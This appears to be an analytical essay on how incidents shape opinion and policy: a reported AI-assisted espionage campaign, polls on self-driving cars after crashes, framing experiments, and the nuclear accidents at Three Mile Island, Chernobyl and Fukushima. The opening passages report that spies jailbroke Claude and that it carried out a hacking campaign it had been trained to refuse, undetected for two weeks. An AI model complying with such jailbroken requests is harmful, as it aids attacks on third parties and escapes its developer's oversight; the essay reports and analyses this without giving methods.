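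Others see AI as another tool that criminals use. People chose the targets and decided what to take, and Graham acknowledged that the campaign used no technique unknown to specialists. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, agreed that AI is not creating new types of threat. He argued that it cuts the time, money and skill that an attack requires, so more people can attempt one. The campaign was not an isolated case. A German research catalogue lists 37 labels for suspected groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, although a company that looks harder for misuse will also find more of it.

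Some people took the campaign as a sign that AI agents are escaping human control. Faegre Drinker's *Wintermute Arrives* (2025), a law firm's blog post, compares Claude to the AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. The comparison is poor because Wintermute schemes to free itself from its restrictions, while Claude followed the spies' orders and asked for their approval. A better argument for this view is that a developer can lose control of a system that its user still controls. The spies could direct Claude throughout, but Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detect them. An AI system can therefore be dangerous without aims of its own if it obeys people who deceive it.

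In a fourth account, careless companies are to blame. Common Dreams reported that Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the disclosure by warning about unregulated AI. At the hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, asked why detection had taken two weeks and said that requests like the spies' should have raised an immediate flag. The criticism is partly fair, because the model complied with requests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. But flagging such requests is harder than Magaziner suggested, because honest security staff make similar ones every day. Judging companies by their disclosures is also a problem, because a developer that never looks for misuse has nothing to disclose, and the public may end up blaming the firms that monitor their models most closely.

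Anthropic's account was that AI is a necessary defence. It asked why anyone should keep developing and releasing models that attackers can misuse, and answered that the same abilities are crucial to defenders. It said its staff had used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data. Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president, told the subcommittees that defenders far outnumber attackers and can use the same automation to repair flaws. Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. Techdirt carried ProPublica's account of a recorded meeting at Microsoft, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws in the company's code. An engineer asked whether the model lived up to Anthropic's hype, and a manager said yes.

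Finding flaws protects nobody until someone repairs them. Coates cited a Verizon report in which organisations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can exploit some known flaws on a large scale within a median of five days. The defence argument also doesn't fully answer Anthropic's question. Microsoft had Mythos because Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, so a developer can equip some defenders without releasing a model publicly. General release would reach the small hospitals and schools that Coates worried about, but it would also reach more attackers.

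### What politicians made of it

Members of the House subcommittees drew further conclusions from the campaign, and many of their remedies had little to do with how AI companies operate.

| Member | What the campaign showed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Ogles, Republican | China tests American defences daily and will learn from being caught | More sharing of information among companies, government and allies |
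| Josh Brecheen, Republican | Such attacks work, so others will follow whatever safeguards American companies adopt | Faster protection of federal networks |
| Shri Thanedar, Democrat | China uses advanced technology against the United States | No advanced chips for China, and a ten-year renewal of the law on sharing cyber-threat information |
| Seth Magaziner, Democrat | China has already attacked with AI, and developers miss warning signs | No advanced chips for China until there is a way to check their use, and basic standards for AI products |
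| Bennie Thompson, Democrat | Hacking is changing quickly while the government loses its experts | Scrutiny of staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency, and openness to skilled immigrants |

Delia Ramirez, another Democrat, submitted a statement about the Department of Homeland Security's own use of AI for surveillance and didn't discuss the campaign.

The campaign supports some of these remedies better than others. It is direct evidence about safeguards and how quickly companies detect misuse, but only indirect evidence about chip exports, because the spies used an American model running on American computers. Graham's argument was about later attacks, in which China might use its own models, which no American company could monitor.

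Some of the facts also changed in the retelling. Magaziner called the campaign the first known "AI-powered cyber attack against our country". In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article on the hearing, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote of about 30 US targets. Graham's written testimony had described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may be American, but Anthropic never said that all the targets were.

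Accounts also differed on how autonomous the operation was. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release announcing the hearing, called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence well. Three weeks later Brecheen, who had signed the letters of invitation, said that complex attacks could now run with little to no human interaction.

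### Who gains from each account

Anthropic's account helped its case for policies it wanted. Graham asked Congress for government testing of models, better sharing of information about threats and restrictions on China's access to chips. The report was also partly an advertisement. A security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese spies would need Anthropic's model if China were doing so well in AI, and Graham told Congress that they had used it because American technology was the state of the art. But the company also had to make the damaging admission that strangers had jailbroken its main product.

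Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his view that stricter rules would hurt open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta published open models, so it stood to lose from such rules. But LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and was still arguing for open models in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, which suggests that he believed in them and was not only defending his employer's interests.

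In October 2025, a month before the espionage report, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Because of that timing, his accusation can't have been a judgement on the report's evidence. It also suited Sacks, a White House adviser who blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), but Sacks was still repeating it in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

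Security specialists can gain from either reaction, since exposing a weak report improves a researcher's reputation and alarm brings business to firms that sell training or protection. An incident also makes campaigners' warnings about the future easier to believe. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, used a 2026 data theft to introduce the claim that language models "dramatically lower the bar" for cyberattacks. The group's interest in making this claim doesn't make it wrong, and Coates made much the same claim to Congress.

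### Whether frames change minds

Three recent studies tested how people respond to messages about AI, though none used a security incident. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) recruited 1,491 people from a nationally representative panel of American adults for *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. Each participant read three short news excerpts, on language, medicine and dating. The excerpts described advances in AI for 744 participants and other scientific advances in the same fields for the other 747. Participants rated their trust in each advance from 1 to 5.

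| Field | AI excerpt | Other excerpt | How much less people trusted the AI advance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An early-stage treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 |

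Participants also reported whether they understood the advance, thought it would benefit humanity, and felt afraid or excited. Differences in these four answers accounted for about 90 percent of the gap in medicine, 64 percent in dating and 46 percent in language. The largest factor was lack of excitement in medicine, doubt about the benefit in dating, and fear in language.

The excerpts differed in more than whether they involved AI. A chatbot companion is a product that might replace a partner, while a study of brain chemistry only explains why people fall in love, so a reader could distrust the first without distrusting AI. The medical excerpts, which both described ways of dealing with cancer, were the best matched and produced the smallest gap. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that news about AI lowers trust. The researchers' Brookings commentary,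 *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, warns that low trust could lead to "hasty or overly restrictive regulations", though the experiment didn't ask anybody about regulation. That warning is also a frame, with public mistrust as the problem and better communication as the remedy.

In a preregistered experiment in June 2023, Dobber and colleagues tested how the framing of articles about AI affects readers. Each of 658 people in the Netherlands read one of six articles. Five were about generative AI and disinformation, in neutral, alarmist, loss-focused, gain-focused and reassuring versions, and the sixth, the control, was about older workers. The researchers expected the alarmist and loss-focused versions to make readers unsure what was true, and so drive them towards journalism. Instead, trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower on a seven-point scale after the alarmist article than after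 the control, and 0.35 lower after the loss-focused one. Readers' certainty when judging whether news pictures were real didn't change detectably.

This is weak evidence that framing was responsible, because readers of the negative articles didn't differ reliably from readers of the neutral article about AI. The study also compared five articles with the control on six outcomes, and chance alone would make one or two of those 30 comparisons look significant. The two significant results are somewhat more credible because they came from the two negative articles and concerned the same outcome. If the effect is real, journalists who report alarmingly on AI fakes may damage trust in their own work.

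Campaigners run their own tests to decide which frame to use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to demand rules for AI. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which message in each set was most likely and which least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and messages about human extinction came last. The paper openly recommends raising public concern with vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", which is the strategy Kuran and Sunstein attribute to availability entrepreneurs.

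The scores are relative, so messages about extinction may still have an effect despite ranking last. The scores don't show whether these messages crowd out concern about present harms. The test also recorded what people said would move them to act, not whether they acted.

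## How long public opinion stays changed

Experiments on framing measure people's views minutes after they read an article. To find out whether a change of opinion lasts, a pollster has to ask the same question before an incident, soon after it and then for years. AAA, the American motoring association, has come close to this by polling Americans since 2016 about whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Several well-known crashes happened in that time. These were accidents with no attacker, so they are only a rough guide to how opinion changes after a jailbreak or a deepfake fraud.

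### AAA's polls since 2017

| Poll | Method | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Telephone | 78% | | |
| December 2017 | Telephone | 63% | | |
| April 2018 | Telephone | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| January 2019 | Telephone | 71% | | |
| January 2020 | Panel, mostly online | About 60% (by subtraction) | 12% | 28% |
| 2021 | Panel, mostly online | 54% | 14% | 32% |
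| 2022 | Panel, mostly online | 55% | | |
| January 2023 | Panel, mostly online | 68% | | |
| January 2024 | Panel, mostly online | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| January 2025 | Panel, mostly online | 61% | 13% | |

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported the first three readings, and AAA (2019) published the fourth. Albany CEO (2021) reported the 2021 results, and *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (F&I and Showroom, 2025) gives the exact figure for 2025.

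These polls form two series because AAA changed its method. *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned that its results were not directly comparable with earlier ones, but a later AAA release dates the break in comparability to 2021. The 2020 result therefore can't safely be placed in either series.

The new survey method probably explains most of the fall in the share of people who were afraid, from 71 percent in 2019 to 54 percent in 2021. Only 7 percent of people told a telephone interviewer in April 2018 that they were unsure, compared with 32 percent under the new method in 2021. Among people who took a side, 78 percent were afraid in April 2018 and 79 percent in 2021.

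### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber halted its tests in four cities.

AAA interviewed 1,014 people from April 5 to 8, and 73 percent were afraid to ride, 10 points more than in December. The rise was too large to be sampling error. For two random samples of about 1,000 people, the 95 percent margin of error on the change is about 4 points, so the real rise was probably between 6 and 14 points. AAA's margin of 4 points for each poll is wider than random sampling alone would give, and it puts the rise between roughly 4 and 16 points.

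The calculation rules out chance but doesn't identify the cause. IndustryWeek's *Fear of Robot Rides Rises Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* mentions a second fatal crash that March, of a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver. AAA asked people about riding in a self-driving car, and the Tesla crash may have frightened would-be passengers more than Herzberg's death because it killed the person in the driver's seat, while Herzberg was on foot.

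Other pollsters had found little willingness to ride in self-driving cars before either crash. RTInsights' *Is American Consumer Support For Self-Driving Cars Dying?* reports that Gallup found 25 percent willing in October 2017 and Reuters found 27 percent in January 2018. A Brookings survey published after the crashes found 21 percent. The questions differed, but the gap is small.

The size of any lasting effect depends on what would have happened without the crashes. The share of drivers who were afraid had fallen by 15 points during 2017. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 45 percent in January 2019. It was actually 71 percent, which would mean a lasting effect of roughly 25 points. But the December 2017 reading may have been unusually low. The four telephone polls average 71 percent, and if that was the normal level, opinion had returned to normal by January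 2019 and the crashes had no lasting effect.

AAA's explanation became more cautious over time. After the April poll, its engineering director, Greg Brannon, said that any incident involving a self-driving car was likely to shake trust. In 2019 he said that attention to incidents might be keeping fear high, but that the cause could also be "a fear of the unknown".

Some extra worry about Uber's self-driving cars was reasonable after the crash. Traffic crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven in the United States, and Uber's test cars had driven only about 3 million miles. If they had been as safe as human drivers, the chance of a death by then would have been about 3 percent. The crash was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which ran on different software.

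### The 2023 rise and the Cruise crash

Fear rose more in 2022 than it had after the Tempe crash, though no crash that year was as famous. In AAA's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* (2023), Brannon said that AAA hadn't expected such a dramatic decline in trust, but that crashes caused by over-reliance on existing driver assistance made it less surprising. Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" system can't explain the rise, because it came the month before AAA published (WTOP, 2023), after AAA had finished interviewing in mid-January. Many small stories may have raised fear the way one large story is supposed to, or opinion may move this much from year to year.

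In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. When AAA polled again in January 2024, 66 percent of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars, 2 points lower than before the crash, although Carey's article for AAA mentioned "recent incidents" in its subheading.

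YouGov also found no sign of lasting damage. In December 2024, more Americans were enthusiastic about driverless cars, willing to try one and convinced they were safe than in September 2023, just before the Cruise crash. The crash may have slowed this improvement, but fear did not visibly rise.

### Waymo's growth and the people who ride

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since made robotaxis an ordinary service in some American cities. Oh (2026) reported that Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in 2026. According to FutureSearch (2026), a spokesperson gave a similar weekly figure in November.

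National opinion has changed much less. AAA's 2025 figure of 61 percent was 5 points lower than the year before, within the margin of about 6 points for a difference between those two polls. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reported that 53 percent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll from May, 32 percent were enthusiastic about the technology, compared with 35 percent in December 2024, a difference that could be due to chance. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) compared Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. The share of people who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19 to 31 percent, but the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19 percent.

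People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40 percent of riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026), which used a broader definition of comfort, found that 72 percent of riders were comfortable, compared with 21 percent of everyone else.

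Nervous people are less likely to take a ride, so riding probably caused only part of this 51-point gap. Even if it caused all of it, the effect on national opinion would be small. Batur and Pendyala estimate that 7 percent of adults have ridden, so riding would have raised the national average by less than 4 points (7 percent of 51).

Living where driverless cars operate may also make people more accepting of them, although the evidence conflicts. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reported greater acceptance in cities where Waymo operates, but Waymo may have chosen those cities partly because their residents were receptive. In a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates, most remained sceptical of the service's safety (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

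Driver-assistance systems provide better evidence for the effect of personal use. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly surveys of about 2,000 people. Trust in systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises rose, and concern about them fell, while trust in fully self-driving cars declined. Autopilot is a supervised system and was involved in one of the fatal crashes of March 2018, so if crashes were the main influence, trust in supervised systems should have fallen too. But millions of people now drive cars with these features, and few have ridden in a robotaxi. Security worries follow the same pattern. In 2025, 68 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about hacking of fully self-driving cars, compared with 36 percent for supervised systems.

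The foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have hurt their reputation, but its surveys didn't test this.

### Opinion of AI in general

Americans' views of AI as a whole improved for two years and then worsened. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a yearly survey with Bentley University, the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then fell from 31 to 27 percent in the last year.

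International surveys show a different pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Ipsos polls in which the share of people whom AI products make nervous rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 52 percent again in 2025. Ipsos changed the countries it covered, which may account for some of the increase. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that seems a likelier cause than any security incident. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025.

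Polls on AI are comparable only when the wording is the same. In an April poll by Echelon Insights (2026), 53 percent of respondents had a favourable impression of AI and 40 percent an unfavourable one. Only 9 percent of Gallup's respondents said that AI does more good than harm, partly because 52 percent chose another option, that it does equal amounts of both.

An incident could have caused the 2026 turn in American opinion. Anthropic's report on AI-assisted espionage, for example, appeared in November 2025. But AI incidents are now so frequent that almost any turn in a yearly poll will follow one, so the timing is weak evidence that an incident caused it.

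Worry about jobs is a better explanation than security incidents, for two reasons. First, adults under 30, the age group that soured most on AI, also became much more worried about work. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points in a year, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13, to 75 percent. Second, fewer people than in 2023 said that AI is worse than humans at driving, financial advice or medical advice. This fits a fear of losing work to capable AI better than a reaction to security incidents, which are evidence that AI fails. Still, the job figures show only that the two worries rose together, and a general dislike of AI could have raised both.

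Familiarity seems to reassure drivers, but it didn't reassure Gallup's respondents. The share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 percent in two years, while opinion got worse. One possible reason is that passengers want a car to drive well, but employees may not want an AI to do their jobs well. Concern about jobs also affects views of driverless cars. Most Americans in a University of California San Diego study worried that the cars could lead to job losses (described by HealthDay, 2026), and *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are what British people fear most about them.

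### What could preserve or erode a belief

Repetition can keep an incident in people's minds after the original coverage has ended. AAA's poll gives newspapers a regular reason to mention old crashes. The Los Angeles Times article *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* covered the January 2019 results and reminded readers that the previous survey had come out nine weeks after Uber's self-driving car killed a pedestrian.

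Incidents are easier to keep citing when they have a name. "Three Mile Island" is shorthand for an argument about nuclear power, and "Arup" is starting to become shorthand for deepfake fraud. Few people could cite the very similar theft of May 2024, because the police never named the trading company. That theft was also much smaller, so the missing name may not be the main reason it faded.

Laws and organisations can outlast the alarm that created them. After Love Canal, the Superfund law kept officials working on waste sites for years, which gave journalists a steady supply of stories. Organisations can also work to calm the public. In January 2019, Waymo, Cruise and 22 others formed a coalition to ease fears about self-driving cars through test rides and workshops.

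Using a technology can reduce people's fear of it, as seems to have happened with driver assistance. Competing news probably affects attention more than opinion, because a person who stops thinking about deepfakes may still give pollsters the same answer as before. Habituation, meaning a weaker reaction to each repeat of a similar event, could explain why the Cruise crash changed opinion so little. By late 2023 Americans had been reading about self-driving crashes for over five years, and they learned little from one more.

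People's opinions and behavior can also change in different directions. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew.

### Separating an incident from a trend

Yearly polls can't isolate the effect of one event. Several kinds of study could:

- Frequent polling would show whether opinion changed within days of an incident or was already moving.
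- If an incident happens while a pollster is interviewing, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Had AAA been in the middle of a poll when Herzberg died, three months of other news would not have stood between its two readings.
- A comparison group would show what happened to opinion where the incident got little coverage.
- An experiment in which only some participants read about an incident could question everyone again six months later.

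Some of the data for AI already exists. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) uses the polling company Morning Consult's daily tracking of trust in dozens of AI brands. The report's trend lines show monthly or quarterly averages, which would hide a dip that lasted a week. Morning Consult conducts between 700 and 5,000 interviews per brand per country each month. A month-to-month change could be chance if it is less than about 5 points with 700 interviews, or about 2 points with 5,000.

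Comparing brands can also fail to separate an incident's effect from a general trend. Suppose trust in Anthropic had fallen after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, and trust in OpenAI had fallen equally. Trust could have been falling generally, or people could have lost trust in the whole industry because of one company's trouble, as participants did in the experiments on algorithmic transference. Comparing countries with heavy and light coverage of the withdrawal would help to distinguish these explanations.

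Long-term follow-up is the hardest part to arrange. The AAA Foundation got it by chance when 316 drivers answered its survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had first preferred a fully self-driving car, 57 percent later preferred less automation. That was only about 28 people, and because they had started at the top of the scale, any change had to be toward less automation.

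## What accidents did to earlier technologies

AAA's polls on self-driving cars go back only to 2016. Nuclear power has a much longer record, with polls, construction figures and laws from before and after three famous accidents. People who expect an AI disaster to change policy often cite these accidents, though none was an attack.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed, so the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back its emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

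The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the 2 million people around Three Mile Island received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators usually assume, that would cause about one extra cancer death among the 2 million, roughly 400,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. Researchers at the University of North Carolina argued in 1997 that the accident had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. A University of Pittsburgh team that followed 32,135 nearby residents until 1998 found nearly the same number of cancers as expected. Walker (2004) describes both studies in *Three Mile Island*. He was the NRC's historian, though he says the agency put no restrictions on him.

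About 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island after the accident, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international politics, although the governor had advised only pregnant women and pre-school children to go. Twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in more than 600 cinemas. One of its characters warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. After the accident, officials contradicted each other for days.

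The flight looks like an overreaction now, because so little radiation escaped. But nobody knew at the time that the core had melted. Officials underestimated the damage to the reactor when they reassured people, and Walker believes they would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known about the melted core.

Walker collects polls from before and after the accident.

| Pollster and question | Before | April 1979 |
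|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: build more nuclear plants? | 69% for, 21% against (July 1977) | 46% for, 41% against |
| New York Times–CBS: build one in your community? | 55% for, 33% against (July 1977) | 38% for, 56% against |
| Harris: build more nuclear plants? | 57% for (October 1978) | 52% for, 42% against |

Support for building more nuclear plants fell by 23 points in the Times/CBS polls and by 5 in the Harris polls. Question wording may explain part of the gap. But Harris had last asked less than six months before the accident in Pennsylvania, while the Times and CBS had last asked 20 months before it, so some of the 23-point drop may have come earlier. Even in April 1979, the month after the accident, 65 percent of Americans told Gallup that they opposed closing every reactor.

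In April 1979, just after the accident at Three Mile Island, 69 percent of people living nearby approved of how the government had managed it. By the following March only 32 percent did. In the meantime the public had read transcripts of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's confused meetings, and two official inquiries had severely criticised the agency.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the main problem was people rather than equipment. Operators had too little training, and the control room was confusing. An almost identical failure had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator closed a backup valve in time. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nor the reactor's manufacturer effectively warned other plants.

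The reforms dealt with these causes directly. The NRC tightened operator licensing, created an office to study data from working reactors, and required an emergency plan for new licences. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which rates plants and embarrasses the executives of those that rate poorly. Automatic shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure both fell after the mid-1980s. The regulator and the industry drew narrow lessons that the evidence supported, whatever the public concluded about nuclear power.

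### Whether the accident ended nuclear building

Orders for nuclear plants in the United States fell sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which a popular account blames for ending nuclear construction there. American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973, but Walker counts only 11 orders from 1975 to 1978. Koomey and Hultman (2011) give the reasons for the decline in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*. Growth in electricity demand slowed from about 7 percent a year to around 3 percent after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then rose to about 20 percent around 1980, which hurt nuclear plants especially because most of their cost comes before they sell any power.

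About 40 percent of American utilities' reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, a finding that Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

About 60 percent of cancellations came after the accident, so it may still have done great damage. New safety rules made half-built plants more expensive, as Koomey and Hultman accept. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, go much further and argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but by 1978, the year before the accident, the Department of Energy had cut its forecast to 500 at most and perhaps only 200.

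Other countries provide a rough comparison. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, analysed reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Three Mile Island had no negative effect on construction worldwide. An earlier study that Csereklyei discusses found a negative effect, so the question remains open. Koomey and Hultman add that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without any comparable accident. Three Mile Island probably prolonged an American slump in reactor orders that had begun about five years earlier, but nobody can say whether orders would otherwise have recovered in the 1980s.

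### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, during a safety test at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, operators lost control of a reactor whose design made it unstable. Explosions blew the roof off the building, which had no containment structure like the one that held at Three Mile Island. Walker estimates that about 7 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with fewer than 20 at Three Mile Island. Thirty-one workers and firefighters soon died, and thousands of children later developed thyroid cancer. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from a few thousand to more than 100,000.

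The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on giving other countries early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping each other after it. *The Option Space* credits the speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and staff who could draft a treaty.

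It also mattered that the conventions required little. Neither restricts which reactors a country may build or run, so governments that disagreed about nuclear power could still agree that neighbours should be warned. Plant operators went further on safety by founding a worldwide association modelled on INPO, but membership is voluntary.

Each country's response depended heavily on its domestic politics. A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of all four of the country's reactors. Finland stopped new construction and resumed it by 2005. Sweden had decided to phase out nuclear power after Three Mile Island. When fallout from Chernobyl landed on Sweden, its government didn't speed up the phase-out, despite great public pressure. About two thirds of Sweden's plants were still running at the end of 2010, the original deadline.

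*The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compares Swedish municipalities by how much radioactive caesium from Chernobyl fell on them. Wind and rain determined where it fell, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. Voters in high-fallout areas were more likely to choose the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after adjusting for their earlier views on nuclear power. The effect came mainly from people who followed local media closely, so the contamination seems to have changed votes largely through news about it.

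Chernobyl's effect on reactor construction is easy to overstate. Csereklyei found that the accident reduced construction worldwide and that the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of operating reactors dropped sharply right after 1986, mostly in democracies. Much of that drop must reflect decisions from the 1970s, because reactors take many years to build. Utilities had ordered the reactors due to open in 1987 long before the accident, and American utilities had placed no orders since 1978.

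Makarin and his co-authors have better evidence about who used the accident. After Chernobyl, but not before it, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. Donors may have picked politicians who were already changing their minds, so the American result doesn't prove that donations changed votes. It does suggest that an accident can help groups that opposed the technology for other reasons.

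### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident is rated 7 on the IAEA's seven-point severity scale, the same as Chernobyl, though it released far less radioactive material. One estimate is that it will eventually cause 130 extra cancer deaths, too few for a health study to detect.

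This time governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. The accident did less harm abroad, and the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in international law, so there was less need for a new treaty. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the record better than the idea that the world cared less.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany passed a law to close all its reactors and shut the last of them in 2023. An earlier German government had made a similar decision in 2000, so a phase-out plan and its supporters already existed, although a later government had extended the reactors' lives shortly before the accident. Japan shut down every reactor, then restarted some of them, and by 2022 its government was again promoting nuclear power. China continued to build reactors.

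Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010 and 44 percent did in 2016. Six years is too long an interval to attribute the whole fall to the 2011 Fukushima accident. Support was back at 61 percent by 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* In separate polling by Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in the subject, support rose from about half of Americans in 1983 to about three quarters in 2026, a period that included the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents.

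People remain more cautious about nuclear power in their own area. Gallup (2026) found 53 percent against a local nuclear plant and 45 percent in favour, compared with 63 and 34 percent in 2001. Although Three Mile Island's name is still associated with nuclear disaster, its undamaged reactor ran from 1985 until 2019, and its owner hopes to restart it before the end of 2027, according to Acharya's *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026). ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) lists Three Mile Island among three closed American plants that companies are reviving, largely to supply data centres.

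### Aviation

Airliner crashes have killed far more people than reactor accidents in the West, but people kept flying. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Cheaper tickets and rising incomes explain much of that growth, but it would not have happened if crashes had frightened people away from flying.

Under an international rule, the only purpose of a crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't write regulations, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Separating investigation from blame gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

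Aviation also began collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely cleared the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots of any airline can report such errors. Three years after the TWA crash, the nuclear industry likewise failed to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse, although aviation already had a reporting system to address that problem.

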